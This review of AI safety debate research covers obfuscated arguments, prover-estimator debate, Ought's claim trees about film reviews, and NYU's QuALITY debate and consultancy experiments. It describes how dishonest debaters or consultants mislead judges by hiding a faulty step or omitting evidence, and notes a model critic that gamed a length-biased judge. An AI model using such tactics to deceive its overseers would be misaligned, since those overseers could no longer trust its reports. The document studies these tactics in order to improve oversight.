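### The obfuscated argument problem

These rules work against a dishonest debater if the honest one can find the flaw in the argument. Barnes played both sides of a debate about whether water would squirt further from one pipe than from another. She was sure that without friction it had to squirt equally far from both, because otherwise it would be possible to build a perpetual motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, which relates lower pressure in a fluid to faster flow, seemed to show that the pressure was higher in one pipe and so its water would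 go further. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure that this argument was wrong, but she couldn't find the flaw.

Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument, meaning a long argument that reaches a wrong conclusion through a faulty step neither debater can find, even though both know the conclusion is wrong. A few faulty steps are enough to invalidate the argument, but it has so many steps that a random sample is unlikely to include a faulty one. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

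But a dishonest debater can say the same about a long argument that is correct. In both cases, the judge hears one debater say that the argument is reliable and the other say that there must be a mistake somewhere. The steps the judge checks will all be right if the argument is correct, and almost all will be right if it is obfuscated. The honest debater could resolve this by convincing the judge that the opponent would have found a mistake if there were one, but may have no way to show this.

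Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. A computer can quickly and reliably show that the number isn't prime, but finding its factors is extremely hard. The honest debater cites this test to argue that the number has smaller prime factors. The dishonest debater picks a number X and says that there are no factors below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest debater doesn't know which. The dishonest debater then divides whichever range the honest debater challenges, and this repeats. The debate will almost certainly end at a small range with no factor in it, where the judge finds that the dishonest debater is right.

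They didn't think this example would defeat debate. The proof that the test works is short enough to check, and a judge might learn that finding a mistake in such a proof is much easier than finding the factors of a huge number. They were more worried about arguments with no such obvious difference.

In their recipe for these arguments, the dishonest debater defends a false claim F by picking a related statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, then arguing that A is true and that A implies F. Exactly one of these two claims is wrong. If A is true, the second is wrong. If A is false, only the first is wrong, because in formal logic a false statement implies anything. If neither debater knows whether A is true, neither knows which claim is wrong. The dishonest debater can then defend each claim in the same way, using a new statement each time. This gives four claims with one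 mistake, then eight, and 128 after seven rounds. In a physics debate, the statements also have to sound like something an honest expert would say.

A few spot checks do little against this. If one step in a hundred is wrong, a judge who checks five at random has a five per cent chance of finding it, and would need fifty checks for an even chance. A debate that follows a single line of argument to one step will reach the mistake once in a hundred times, so the dishonest debater would win the other 99 and training would reward it for lying. But if at least twenty of the hundred steps had to be wrong for the conclusion to fail, a judge checking five at random would find a bad step in a false argument at least 68 per cent of the time.

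Barnes and Christiano concluded that we can trust a long argument only if it is still short enough to search for mistakes or robust enough that a few mistakes wouldn't matter. Honest arguments about physics often weren't robust. They drew up two partial trees of honest arguments, and each had around thirty questions with less than half the tree filled in. At the ends of the branches, the debaters' probabilities differed little, at most about 100 against 96 per cent. The judge often had to be at least 99 per cent sure of a claim to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably too much to ask.

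One reader suggested that the honest debater could start a debate about whether the opponent's argument was obfuscated. Barnes agreed that this was the obvious next step, but an expert may be suspicious only because years of solving problems have made one approach feel cleaner than another, which is hard to justify to a layperson. She told Filan that in mechanics she might notice a simpler argument from energy, but in quantum physics she would have no idea what a reasonable argument looks like.

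Another reader proposed that both debaters write out their whole argument in advance, so that each could quote the other's unsupported claims. Barnes replied that this works, but only if the argument is short enough to write out. This requirement reduces the class of problems debate can solve from PSPACE or NEXP to MA, where a judge with access to random numbers can check a single helper's written proof in polynomial time. The earlier results had assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the mistake.

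This seriously limits debate's intended use. Experts can often be justifiably 90 per cent confident in an answer but unable to write, in a reasonable time, an argument that a layperson could check step by step. Debate can still help with arguments too long for a person to check unaided, but Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions would need another method. They suggested looking for kinds of argument in which debaters can reliably find mistakes, or for ways to trust what a model has learned from data without making it argue every point.

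Their evidence consists of examples. They published no table of judges' accuracy, did not say how many debates they ran, and did not report reaching the 90 per cent target. As far as they could tell, a debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they had studied. But when a reader asked whether they had shown the arguments to other experts to see whether those experts could find the mistakes, Barnes answered "Not systematically". She also told Filan that they had not "robustly experimentally shown" that people can do this in general. The examples show that the rules have a gap, but not how often a dishonest debater could exploit it.

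### Prover-estimator debate

Shah and colleagues still listed obfuscated arguments as an open problem in 2025. That year Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a form of debate in which nobody has to find the hidden mistake. The debaters have different jobs:

1. The prover answers the question and breaks the argument for it into a few smaller claims.
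2. The estimator gives a probability that each claim is true.
3. The prover picks one of the claims and says whether the estimate is too high, too low or about right.
4. The prover breaks that claim down in turn, and they continue until they reach a claim that a person can judge directly.

The prover scores in a round if the estimator's probability for a claim differs from the probability implied by its estimates for the smaller claims, and the difference is in the direction the prover predicted. In the last round, the comparison is with the human judge's answer. The stakes rise each round, so a late win for the prover makes up for its earlier losses.

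Suppose a dishonest prover presents an argument with a hundred steps, one of them wrong, and neither side knows which. The estimator can say that exactly one step is wrong and that each has a 99 per cent chance of being true. The prover's reward depends on the size of the estimator's error, so it has to find a step where the estimate is badly off. If it picks a step at random, that step is almost certainly true, the estimate was only one percentage point too low, and the prover gains almost nothing. The dishonest prover therefore loses if nobody can find the mistake, whereas in the older game the honest debater lost.

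A dishonest estimator can use the same defence against an honest prover whose hundred steps are all correct. It again claims that one step is wrong and that the conclusion is therefore false, and it gives each step a 99 per cent chance of being correct. It is completely wrong about the conclusion but only one percentage point off on any step, so the honest prover gains little by exposing the error.

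Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require an honest prover's argument to be stable. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being changed from its true value, the conclusion has at most a probability ρε of changing. In the hundred-step argument, ρ is 100, because a one per cent chance of error at each step can be enough to overturn the conclusion with certainty.

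For comparison, suppose the claim is that most studies show a drug works, and two thirds of them do. To overturn the majority, a quarter of the favourable studies, or a sixth of all studies, would have to be wrong. Each favourable study therefore needs at least a 25 per cent chance of being wrong before the conclusion can change with certainty, so ρ is only 4.

An honest prover can win if it has a stable argument and knows the correct answer to every claim in it. A dishonest prover does badly on average whether or not its argument is stable. True answers with only fragile arguments get rejected, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard as erring on the side of safety.

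The guarantee depends on other strong assumptions. The two debaters must have similar knowledge and abilities, as two copies of one model would. Otherwise, the prover might know of a mistake that the estimator can't detect. Training must let the estimator adapt fully to each change in the prover's strategy, and the human judgments at the end must be correct. The estimator's work also grows exponentially with the number of claims in a round, so the hundred-step argument would have to be spread over several rounds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues have since corrected an error in the definition of stability in an earlier version of the main theorem.

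Barnes was impressed by the mathematics in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, but commenting on its announcement by Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025), she wrote that it should not substantially change views on whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and that the method does not solve the examples from 2020. Rejecting every argument that might be obfuscated is always safe, but she and Christiano had wanted a way to accept the long, correct ones. The method still excludes any argument that needs all its steps to be right.

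She also acknowledged that the honest debaters in 2020 might have used the wrong tactics. They could perhaps have relied more on independent lines of evidence. For the ice cube, a debater might argue separately from weight and from energy, so that a mistake in one argument would not affect the other. Brown-Cohen and Irving prove that stable arguments exist when there is enough independent evidence, but say that their work does not settle whether most questions have such arguments in practice. A judge would also have to be able to tell whether the evidence is independent.

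*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* offers a simpler method for the same kinds of question. One debater breaks a claim down, and the other either picks a part to pursue or wins by showing that the argument is too sensitive to small errors. If the first debater says that two thirds of the published papers support a claim and the majority in fact doesn't, at least a quarter of the supposedly favourable papers must be bad, so the opponent has at least a one in four chance of finding a bad one by picking at random. If the first debater relies on 50 papers out of 99, a single bad paper would reverse the majority, and the opponent can object that the argument is too fragile. This makes honesty the best strategy on every question, not just on average.

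The paper also proves that no method can do better on these questions if it uses human judgment only to get verdicts. To handle more fragile arguments, researchers would have to assume something about how one human judgment relates to another.

Nobody seems to have tried prover-estimator debate with people. *When Debate Fails* (Guan and Hou, 2026) tried it with small language models of one to eight billion parameters on reading questions about long passages, with a larger model in place of the human judge. The training didn't work. In the main run, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60 per cent and the prover hardly changed its behaviour. The prover often broke a claim into parts that had little to do with it. Guan and Hou kept the debates short and did not test arguments with hidden mistakes, so they don't think the result refutes the theory. It does show that models can fail to learn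 a game even when honesty is the best strategy in it.

In the discussion under the 2025 announcement, Irving hoped for more experiments with people and said that studies since the 2020 work had been too underpowered to detect obfuscated arguments. Barnes wanted well-trained judges who engage deeply with each debate, and a standard of very high reliability. She argued that if researchers aim only to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin, they need so many debates that each one has to be cheap and shallow.

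## Arguments about film reviews, judged one step at a time

The research non-profit Ought gave each judge a few hundred characters of text, whereas the OpenAI team gave its judges about an hour with each debate. Ought was studying factored cognition, the idea that a group can do complex intellectual work even if each person sees only a small part of it. If this works for judging arguments, a group could check an argument far too long for any one member to read.

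Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes its first attempts, in which two experts read an album review from the music site Pitchfork and gave rival answers about what the reviewer thought of the album. One of them was trying to mislead the judge, who could read at most 650 characters and ask up to six questions. Nobody could misquote the review. Each question produced another pair of rival answers, and a new judge had to choose between those, perhaps by asking more questions. One game ran for over two months, with 42 questions and 195 assignments shared among 22 people, and never reached a verdict. Ought had hoped that players would discover good strategies, but they mostly found tricks specific to this game. The staff decided to design the arguments themselves, starting with small ones.

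### Building and judging a claim tree

William Saunders and colleagues at Ought reported the next experiment in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). An expert read a film review from the website of the critic Roger Ebert, which also publishes other critics. The expert then wrote a claim about the review that was at least 90 per cent likely to be true or at least 90 per cent likely to be false, such as "The film takes a progressive stance on gender relations." About half the claims were false. Whichever kind it was, the expert had to make the best case for it in the form of a claim tree:

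- At depth 0, the tree is just the claim.
- At depth 1, quotations from the review support the claim directly.
- At depth 2, several subclaims support the claim, and quotations support each subclaim.

A second expert, who had also read the review, tried to undermine each step, but could only quote other passages, without explanation. Each rebuttal could be about 200 characters long.

Judges saw only the step they were judging, not the review or the rest of the tree. A depth-2 tree with three subclaims has four steps. For one step, judges read the main claim, the three subclaims and the rebuttal, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. For each of the other three, different judges read a single subclaim with the quotations for and against it, and estimated how likely that subclaim was. At least four people judged each step.

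Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its tree passed, on the reasoning that an argument for a false claim must go wrong somewhere. A step passed if a chosen percentile of the judges' estimates was above a chosen threshold.

The percentile and the threshold both affect whether a step passes. Suppose four judges rate a step at 20, 70, 90 and 95 per cent. The step passes if the median, 80, has to be above 75, or if the 25th percentile, 57.5, has to be above 50. It fails if the 1st percentile, 21.5, has to be above 29. With a low percentile, one sceptical judge can reject a step that the others find convincing.

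### The results and the settings behind them

Ought built 51 trees and had enough judgments to analyse 49 of them, 24 with true claims and 25 with false ones. It collected 2,722 judgments across the three depths.

Without an argument, the judges did no better than chance. Their median estimate was 50 per cent for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they judged 20 of the 51 claims correctly. This confirms that they couldn't tell which claims were true from general knowledge of films.

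For each depth, Ought then looked for the percentile and threshold that accepted the most true claims while ensuring that more than 80 per cent of accepted claims were true. Ought's main concern was to avoid accepting false claims. Its published counts for depths 0 and 1 cover all 51 trees.

| Depth | Percentile | Threshold (%) | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
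| 0 | 72nd | 59 | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55 |
| 1 | 30th | 69 | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65 |
| 2 | 1st | 23 | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69 |

Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 51 per cent, so the 55 per cent at depth 0 means very little. The arguments helped at depths 1 and 2, mostly by getting some true claims accepted, though more than half the true claims still failed. At depth 2, each tree received about 32 estimates on average, so the 1st percentile is close to the lowest estimate any judge gave, and a single very low estimate was enough for the claim to be rejected.

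Ought chose these settings after seeing the data, which inflates the results. The same search at depth 0 found nothing better than 55 per cent, so the search alone probably doesn't explain the higher figures. But the results for the same depth-2 trees depend heavily on the choice of settings, as three other settings show. The counts here were calculated from the rates that Ought published.

| Percentile | Threshold (%) | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy (%) |
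|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 29 | 9 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 67 |
| 25th | 50 | 12 of 24 | 8 of 25 | 59 |
| 50th | 75 | 6 of 24 | 4 of 25 | 55 |

A researcher who had chosen the median and a threshold of 75 in advance would have reported almost no effect. Ought did set a threshold in advance, based on earlier work, but dropped it because the experiment had changed too much for the threshold to be useful.

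The results are fragile because judges disagreed widely about the same step. They also tended to believe what they read, and on most steps their average estimate was above 50 per cent, even when the expert had written the claim to be false. Averaging their estimates would therefore have let more false claims through, which is why the strictest percentile did best.

Some evidence suggests that the judges were detecting real faults. Ought took the 25th percentile of the judges' estimates for each step, then looked at the step with the lowest figure in each tree. That figure was below 25 per cent in nine of the trees for false claims and in only one of the trees for true claims. The other 16 false claims had no step below 25 per cent.

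The experiment doesn't show that splitting an argument into more steps helps. Depth 2 produced 34 correct verdicts out of 49 and depth 1 produced 33 out of 51, a difference that chance could easily explain. Depth 2 also had the advantage that Ought told the experts to write claims that suited depth-2 trees, and that judges who weighed subclaims could read up to 600 characters, compared with 400 for everyone at depth 1. Some participants judged several steps of the same tree, although Ought tried to avoid this and excluded judgments from people who said it had influenced them.

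### A false claim that got through

Ought examined the method's errors at the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50 to find out why it failed. Ought lists nine false claims that passed, one more than its published rates imply.

One example is the claim that "the film features a group of high-school activists". The supporting quotations, as Ought simplified them, were "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". They come from Ignatiy Vishnevetsky's 2013 review of *The East*, a film about an anarchist cell that targets corporations. Someone who sees only these phrases might think "kids" and "brats" mean teenagers. Vishnevetsky means immature adults, and the line about rich kids describes a cliché he accuses the film of repeating.

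The evidence against the claim is scattered through the review. The group lives in a run-down mansion in the woods, and its members include a medic who is "a Stanford-trained former aid worker" and a "den mother and expert hacker". The Stanford phrase would easily fit into a rebuttal, but it shows only that one member is an adult, and a group of school pupils could have an adult medic. The full sentence about rich kids would take up nearly all of the 200 characters, and a judge could still read "kids" literally. The rules did not allow the second expert to write that the activists are adults and that the reviewer calls them kids as an insult, which could have settled the matter.

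Ought described the problem in terms of probability. Let *S* be the false claim, *q* the supporting quotation and *t* the whole review. Then

P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1.

A reader who sees only the quotation thinks the claim is probably true, but after reading the whole review is confident that it is false. A review might be 5,000 characters long, so the second expert had to find a passage about one twenty-fifth as long that would have the same effect as the whole review.

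Quotations help even less when the flaw in an argument is a missing step. In another tree, the main claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics, its criticism of Chinese Communism and its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban. No subclaim established that the reviewer was glad about the spread of the political statement in particular, and the reviewer was actually glad about the spread of the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges missed the gap, and the second expert couldn't show it with a quotation because no sentence in the review explicitly rules out the political reading. Ought found that overlooked gaps of this kind contributed to eight of the nine errors.

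The honest debater in the digit game had a similar difficulty because it couldn't reveal empty space. In both games, the rule that kept the evidence genuine also stopped the honest side from showing that something was absent.

The limit on quotations also hurt true claims, and Ought rejected 12 of them at the same setting. Experts' mistakes in building the trees contributed to eight of these errors, but six involved ambiguous or indirect evidence. For example, one review has a paragraph about the small humiliations that a character named Ruth suffers before she snaps. The whole paragraph makes the film sound good, but no single sentence says so, so an expert limited to a short quotation has little to offer.

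### What changes when no judge sees the whole argument

Ought's experts had opposing aims, like Irving and colleagues' debaters, but a fixed rule decided the outcome instead of one judge who had read the whole exchange. This protects against a judge forgiving a weak step because the whole argument sounds good, but it also means that nobody can notice when two steps contradict each other. The dishonest debaters in the physics experiments, who switched between two meanings of "the iceberg", would have had an easier time if a different judge had read each claim.

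If every step must pass, true claims fail more often as trees grow. Suppose that every claim rests on three others and that judges accept a sound step 90 per cent of the time, independently of the rest. A true claim with a depth-2 tree, which has four steps, then passes 66 per cent of the time. Ought hoped eventually to use trees of depth 5, which would have 121 steps. Even if judges accepted 99 per cent of sound steps, a true claim would then pass only about 30 per cent of the time.

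The number of human judgments is also a problem. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* points out that if each claim splits into *q* parts and the tree has *d* levels, a method that checks every end point needs *q*<sup>*d*</sup> judgments. Debates that pursue one disputed claim at a time need fewer because they leave most of the tree unchecked.

The rule can also be too lenient, because it ignores how doubts add up across steps. If the judges think each of four independent steps is 80 per cent likely to hold, every step passes a 50 per cent threshold, but the chance that all four hold is only 41 per cent. The prover-estimator debate of Brown-Cohen and colleagues uses the probabilities instead of turning each one into a pass or a fail.

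Ought proposed letting the second expert reply with a claim, backed by quotations and open to rebuttal, but hadn't tested this. In the later story experiment by Michael and colleagues, debaters could explain their quotations in free text. But in preliminary experiments for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), which trained language models against a machine judge, a critic with no constraints soon dominated by writing at great length, because the judge favoured long answers. The film reviews suggest that a rule can guarantee quotations and limit length, but should leave the honest side a sentence or two to explain why a quotation misleads. Ought's experiment can't confirm this, because it never included written rebuttals or had one judge read the whole tree.

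Rohin Shah, who summarised the experiment in the Alignment Newsletter in February 2020, warned against reading too much into the low accuracy. He thought it might be specific to film reviews and that accuracy could be higher on questions with clearer answers. Ought had itself suggested trying arguments about arithmetic. Wei Dai, commenting later on Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020), called the results not very conclusive and asked what had happened to the promised follow-up.

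Ought had moved on to Elicit, an AI research assistant that is now a separate company, according to Ought's *Updates*. In an online Q&A in August 2022, Ought said that choosing the right task for these experiments had been about as hard as choosing the right method. When an experiment failed, the researchers couldn't tell whether the method was at fault or whether a simpler task would have given it a fairer test.

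## Human debaters and a story the judge has not read

Ought's experts could quote a film review but not explain what a quotation meant. A group at New York University kept the genuine quotations and let the debaters argue about them in their own words. In two studies from 2022, the group found that the arguments did not help judges. In a third study, a year later, judges did better with two opposed debaters than with a single adviser. The difference in results is hard to interpret because the group had changed almost everything between the earlier studies and the third, including what it compared debate with.

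### The QuALITY questions

All three studies used questions from *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a reading test for language models with 6,737 multiple-choice questions about 381 English texts. Most are old science fiction stories, and the rest are magazine articles and other nonfiction. Samuel Bowman, who worked on the test and on all three debate studies, said in a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (2023), that the stories take 20 to 45 minutes to read.

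Pang and colleagues paid writers to read a whole text and write ten questions about it, each with four options. Five people then tried each question, with 40 seconds to skim or search the text and five more seconds to answer. At least three others answered after reading the whole text with no time limit. If most of the hurried readers got a question wrong and the careful ones got it right, the writer earned a bonus and the question went into a hard subset, which makes up half the test. They dropped any question that most careful readers found ambiguous. When they gave a sample of the questions to new readers, the majority answer of three people was correct for 93.5 per cent of the sample and 89.1 per cent of its hard questions.

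These questions meet most of the requirements that Irving and Askell set out for a debate task. The experimenters know the answer, the wrong options are plausible, and a story is far too long to fit into a debate. The judge can check a quotation, because software can compare it with the text. Judges also start without an opinion, since almost nobody has read these stories. In Michael and colleagues' debates, 91 per cent of judges began with a probability between 45 and 55 per cent. Carro and colleagues argue that to tell whether a debate helped, researchers must know what judges believed beforehand, and obscure fiction makes this easy. Each new story also creates a new information gap and takes only half an hour to read.

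Later researchers, including Khan and colleagues, used the same stories for debates between language models. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* still used the test for such debates in October 2025.

Bowman pointed out that a long enough debate would reveal the whole story, because debaters quote from it in every round. The judge could then read the story and ignore the debaters. Judges also have to stay off the internet, where the stories are freely available.

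### One argument for each side

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) limited debate to opening statements. They hired 14 experienced freelance writers and cut each question to two options, the correct one and a tempting wrong one. Writers argued for an assigned option in up to 500 characters and chose one to three quotations of up to 250 characters each. For each judge who picked the option a writer had argued for, the writer earned 10 cents if it was correct and 50 cents if it was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend. Writers also received a base rate of $18 a text, which brought their pay to about $21 an hour. The published collection covers 112 texts and has 2,944 arguments, half of them for correct answers.

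The judges were 194 workers on Mechanical Turk who had passed a short reading test. Three of them judged each question, and each was paid 15 cents a question, plus 40 cents if they were right. Unlike the judges in most later studies, they could open the whole story, but only for 90 seconds. In one condition they had only the story. In another they also had the quotations both writers had chosen, and could click on one to jump to its place in the story. In the full debate condition they had the writers' arguments as well.

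The table gives the judges' accuracy in per cent. Its rows group the questions by which of Pang and colleagues' readers found the wrong option tempting.

| Readers tempted by the wrong option | Story only | Story and quotations | Story, quotations and arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried and careful | 68.0 | 73.3 | 71.7 |
| Hurried only | 70.2 | 74.0 | 71.2 |
| Careful only | 62.5 | 72.3 | 67.7 |

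Quotations raised accuracy in every row, and adding the arguments then lowered it by 1.6 to 4.6 points. Parrish and colleagues concluded that the arguments had no clear effect.

This finding is narrower than the paper's title suggests. Each writer had picked quotations to win, so judges who saw the quotations without the arguments still saw part of a debate. Judges who saw the full debate did better in every row than those who had only the story. The study shows that adding a paragraph of prose from each side did not help judges more than the selected quotations alone.

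Parrish and colleagues thought mistrust might be one reason the arguments did not help judges. In a survey of 91 judges, 51 said they used the arguments, while 21 had ignored them from the start or given up on them after finding them misleading. However, judges who said they read the arguments were no more accurate than those who said they ignored them. Another possible reason was that the two writers worked independently, so neither pointed out flaws in the other's case. The time limit seems a less likely cause. In a pilot, accuracy was nearly the same with limits of 60, 90 and 120 seconds, and in the main experiment the median judge who was shown quotations finished in under a minute.

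### Adding a reply

The same group next tested whether replies would help. In *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), new writers read the existing arguments and wrote counter-arguments. In one example, the question is what an alien ship is most concerned about. The correct answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its master, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. The writer defending the wrong answer had argued that wanting captives undamaged is typical of bounty hunters. Another writer replied that no bounty hunters appear in the story, and quoted a line in which the masters only wish "to question and examine" the passengers.

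This time, Parrish and colleagues hired 32 freelancers with relevant work experience as judges and kept the 16 who did best in a pilot. The judges had five minutes for each verdict and again had access to the story. They gave one verdict after the opening arguments and another after the replies, using a seven-point slider whose midpoint meant abstaining. For comparison, they judged other questions with the story and the quotations but no arguments.

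At first, judges earned 15 cents for abstaining and 60 cents for a fully confident correct answer, and lost 60 cents for a fully confident wrong answer. Answering was therefore worthwhile only if they were at least 60 per cent sure. The judges were more confident than expected, and some explained that they disliked appearing indecisive. Parrish and colleagues then changed the payments to raise the threshold to 75 per cent.

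The table gives the percentage of verdicts that were correct and incorrect. In the remaining cases the judge abstained.

| Worth answering if | Arguments shown | Correct, first verdict | Incorrect, first verdict | Correct, second verdict | Incorrect, second verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% sure | No | 74.8 | 17.1 | 74.8 | 17.5 |
| 60% sure | Yes | 72.8 | 20.4 | 72.2 | 20.7 |
| 75% sure | No | 63.3 | 13.7 | 66.7 | 13.7 |
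| 75% sure | Yes | 60.6 | 13.3 | 64.7 | 13.3 |

When judges gave an answer under the first payment rule, they were correct about 81 per cent of the time without arguments and 78 per cent with them. Under the stricter rule, they were correct about 82 per cent of the time either way. Neither the arguments nor the replies made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Under the stricter rule, the share of correct verdicts rose from 60.6 to 64.7 per cent after the replies, but it rose almost as much for judges who saw only more quotations.

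Poorly written arguments don't seem to explain the result. The researchers read four of the texts and rated the arguments on a ten-point scale. Both sides averaged above 7, and most replies answered the argument they were written against.

Parrish and colleagues suspected that the questions were the problem. Some have one true answer and one false answer, so the honest writer can win by pointing to facts. Others ask for an interpretation, such as the mood of a story, and both answers may be defensible even though one is better. The writer defending the weaker answer may not have to lie, in which case the honest writer has no lie to expose. They concluded that debate may not suit reading comprehension but might still help with highly technical tasks.

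### Live debates with trained debaters

Michael and colleagues used the same stories, but the judge could see only what the debaters quoted. They recruited 19 people to serve as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with years of training in Jewish legal argument. The debates ran from February to August 2023. According to Bowman, the students came in for several hours a week for several months.

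A session went as follows:

1. The judge read the question and two answers, and gave a starting probability for each.
2. Both debaters wrote an opening statement without seeing the other's.
3. The judge wrote comments or questions, updated the probabilities, which the debaters could see, and decided whether to continue.
4. If the judge continued, the debaters replied one after the other, and the judge took another turn.

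Each speech could be up to 750 characters long, including up to 250 characters of quotations. The software listed the checked quotations for the judge in the order they appear in the story. A full round could reveal at most 1.8 per cent of an average story.

Several of these rules came out of pilot debates. At first, the two debaters continued without the judge until both agreed to stop. Judges in those debates were sometimes left with basic confusions, debaters kept repeating the same points, and the honest debater often stopped too early because the case already seemed obvious.

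Everyone was paid by the hour, and leaderboards gave them a reason to score well. Judges received a logarithmic score, minus 0.05 points each time they chose to continue. With this deduction, a judge who is 90 per cent sure gains by continuing if another round is likely to raise that to 92 per cent. Debaters scored the logarithm of the probability the judge gave to their answer. Their scores had no deduction for length, because a debater who expected to lose could then have gained by losing quickly.

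Michael and colleagues also chose the questions more strictly. They used only hard questions about fiction that every careful reader had answered correctly, and left out any that could be answered from a sentence or two of the story. This probably removed some of the questions of interpretation that had worried Parrish and colleagues.

In the consultancy sessions, the judge knew which answer the adviser was defending, but not whether it was correct. A dishonest adviser therefore couldn't refuse to answer questions, because silence would have revealed that the answer was wrong.

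### Accuracy, length and calibration

Michael and colleagues collected 413 sessions, all with human judges. In some, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, replaced the human debaters.

| Format | Sessions | Judge accuracy (%) | Average rounds | New quotation per round (characters) | Calibration error | Average judge score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human debate | 154 | 84 | 2.7 | 362 | 0.11 | −0.89 |
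| Human consultancy | 96 | 74 | 4.0 | 402 | 0.17 | −1.24 |
| GPT-4 debate | 87 | 78 | 3.8 | 127 | 0.16 | −1.20 |
| GPT-4 consultancy | 76 | 80 | 4.2 | 169 | 0.17 | −1.16 |

With human debaters, judges were ten percentage points more accurate in debates than in consultancies (*p* = 0.04, or 0.0487 when Michael and colleagues allowed for differences in skill between judges). Both *p* values are just below the usual threshold of 0.05. The published error rates correspond to 24 wrong verdicts in debates and 25 in consultancies. If one more debate had ended in a wrong verdict, the same test would have given a *p* value of about 0.06. The data are compatible with a true difference between roughly zero and 21 points.

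The researchers also did not assign sessions to the formats at random throughout the study. They developed consultancy only in June 2023, four months after the debates began, and the group of participants changed. By then the judges had more experience with debates than with consultancies, which may have favoured debate. The researchers also held several debates about the same story and sometimes about the same question, although they found little sign that either the story or the question strongly determined the outcome.

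The difference in length is much clearer. Michael and colleagues say debates were 68 per cent as long as consultancies, which matches the ratio of rounds. But debaters wrote more per round, so the difference in the amount of text was probably smaller. The averages suggest about 3,600 characters for a debate and 4,000 for a consultancy. Debaters revealed 3.5 per cent of the story on average, and consultants 5.8 per cent.

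Even judges with the full text would not have been perfectly accurate, because some official answers are doubtful. Michael and colleagues estimated from the debaters' ratings of the questions that the practical maximum was about 92.5 per cent. The two best judges, who were both among the study's authors, made no mistakes in the 36 debates they judged.

Dishonest human consultants deceived the judge 40 per cent of the time. About half the consultants were dishonest, and judges were right 74 per cent of the time overall, so they must have been right about 88 per cent of the time when the consultant was honest. At those rates, a consultant who was right on nine questions in ten would bring judges to about 85 per cent accuracy, the same as debate. Debate's advantage in this experiment therefore depends on the consultant being wrong on many more than one question in ten.

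To measure calibration, the researchers grouped verdicts into bands of confidence ten points wide and compared the average confidence in each band with the share of correct verdicts. The average gap, called the calibration error, was 11 points for human debates and 17 for human consultancies. Below 90 per cent confidence, judges tended to be underconfident in human debates and overconfident in human consultancies. Above 90 per cent, they were overconfident in every format. When judges of human debates were at least 95 per cent confident, they were right 88 per cent of the time, which is a problem for developers who hope to rely only on confident verdicts. Bowman said that judges still confidently resolved 6 or 7 per cent of the questions for the wrong answer, and that he saw no easy way to make the method really robust.

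The average scores show how hard the task was. A judge who stopped immediately and gave each answer a 50 per cent probability would have scored −1, and judges did better than that on average only in the human debates.

### One question in two formats

Michael and colleagues published a debate and a consultancy on the same question to illustrate how the two differ. In "The Cool War", a comic spy story, the Russian agent Pashkov sells small arms to two Cubans in Stockholm, and the question is why. The correct answer is that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats, and the wrong one is that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

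The dishonest debater quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The honest debater quoted a later passage in which the Cubans, under arrest, say that "a fat little Russian" framed them. After these opening statements, the judge assigned a 70 per cent probability to the wrong answer. When the judge asked whether the Cubans meant Pashkov, the honest debater quoted Pashkov describing himself as short and fat, then quoted the passage in which he takes an invoice that came from the Cubans and leaves it in a stolen car. After three speeches from each side, the judge was 99 per cent sure of the correct answer.

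In the consultancy, a dishonest adviser relied on the same line about the United States. The judge asked what evidence someone defending the other answer would use. The adviser mentioned that the Cubans are arrested with weapons, but left out that they say they were framed. The adviser had quoted the sentence in which Pashkov pockets the invoice, but the judge never learned what Pashkov did with it. The judge also asked for the first and last 500 characters of the story, which didn't help. After eleven speeches, the judge gave the wrong answer a 60 per cent probability and remarked that the adviser might be hiding evidence.

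Checking quotations stops debaters from inventing evidence but not from leaving it out. In Ought's experiment, the honest side couldn't use quotations to show that something was missing from a review. In the story debates, a debater could say that nothing in the story supports the other answer, and an opponent who knew better could refute this with one quotation. A dishonest consultant could make the same claim with no opponent to refute it, and participants recommended this tactic in their feedback sessions. Michael and colleagues suggest that consultants quoted more per round than debaters because a judge can give some credit to a claim that an opponent has left unanswered, while a consultant's claims need evidence every time.

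### Why judges got it wrong

The researchers labelled the causes of every wrong verdict that judges gave when the debaters were human. One verdict could have several causes. The table gives the most common causes as a percentage of the wrong verdicts in each format.

| Cause | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Honest side failed to use important evidence | 46 | 20 |
| Judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 38 | 20 |
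| Dishonest side appealed to a false intuition | 29 | 24 |
| Judge stopped after one round | 25 | 8 |
| Debaters did not answer each other | 21 | 0 |
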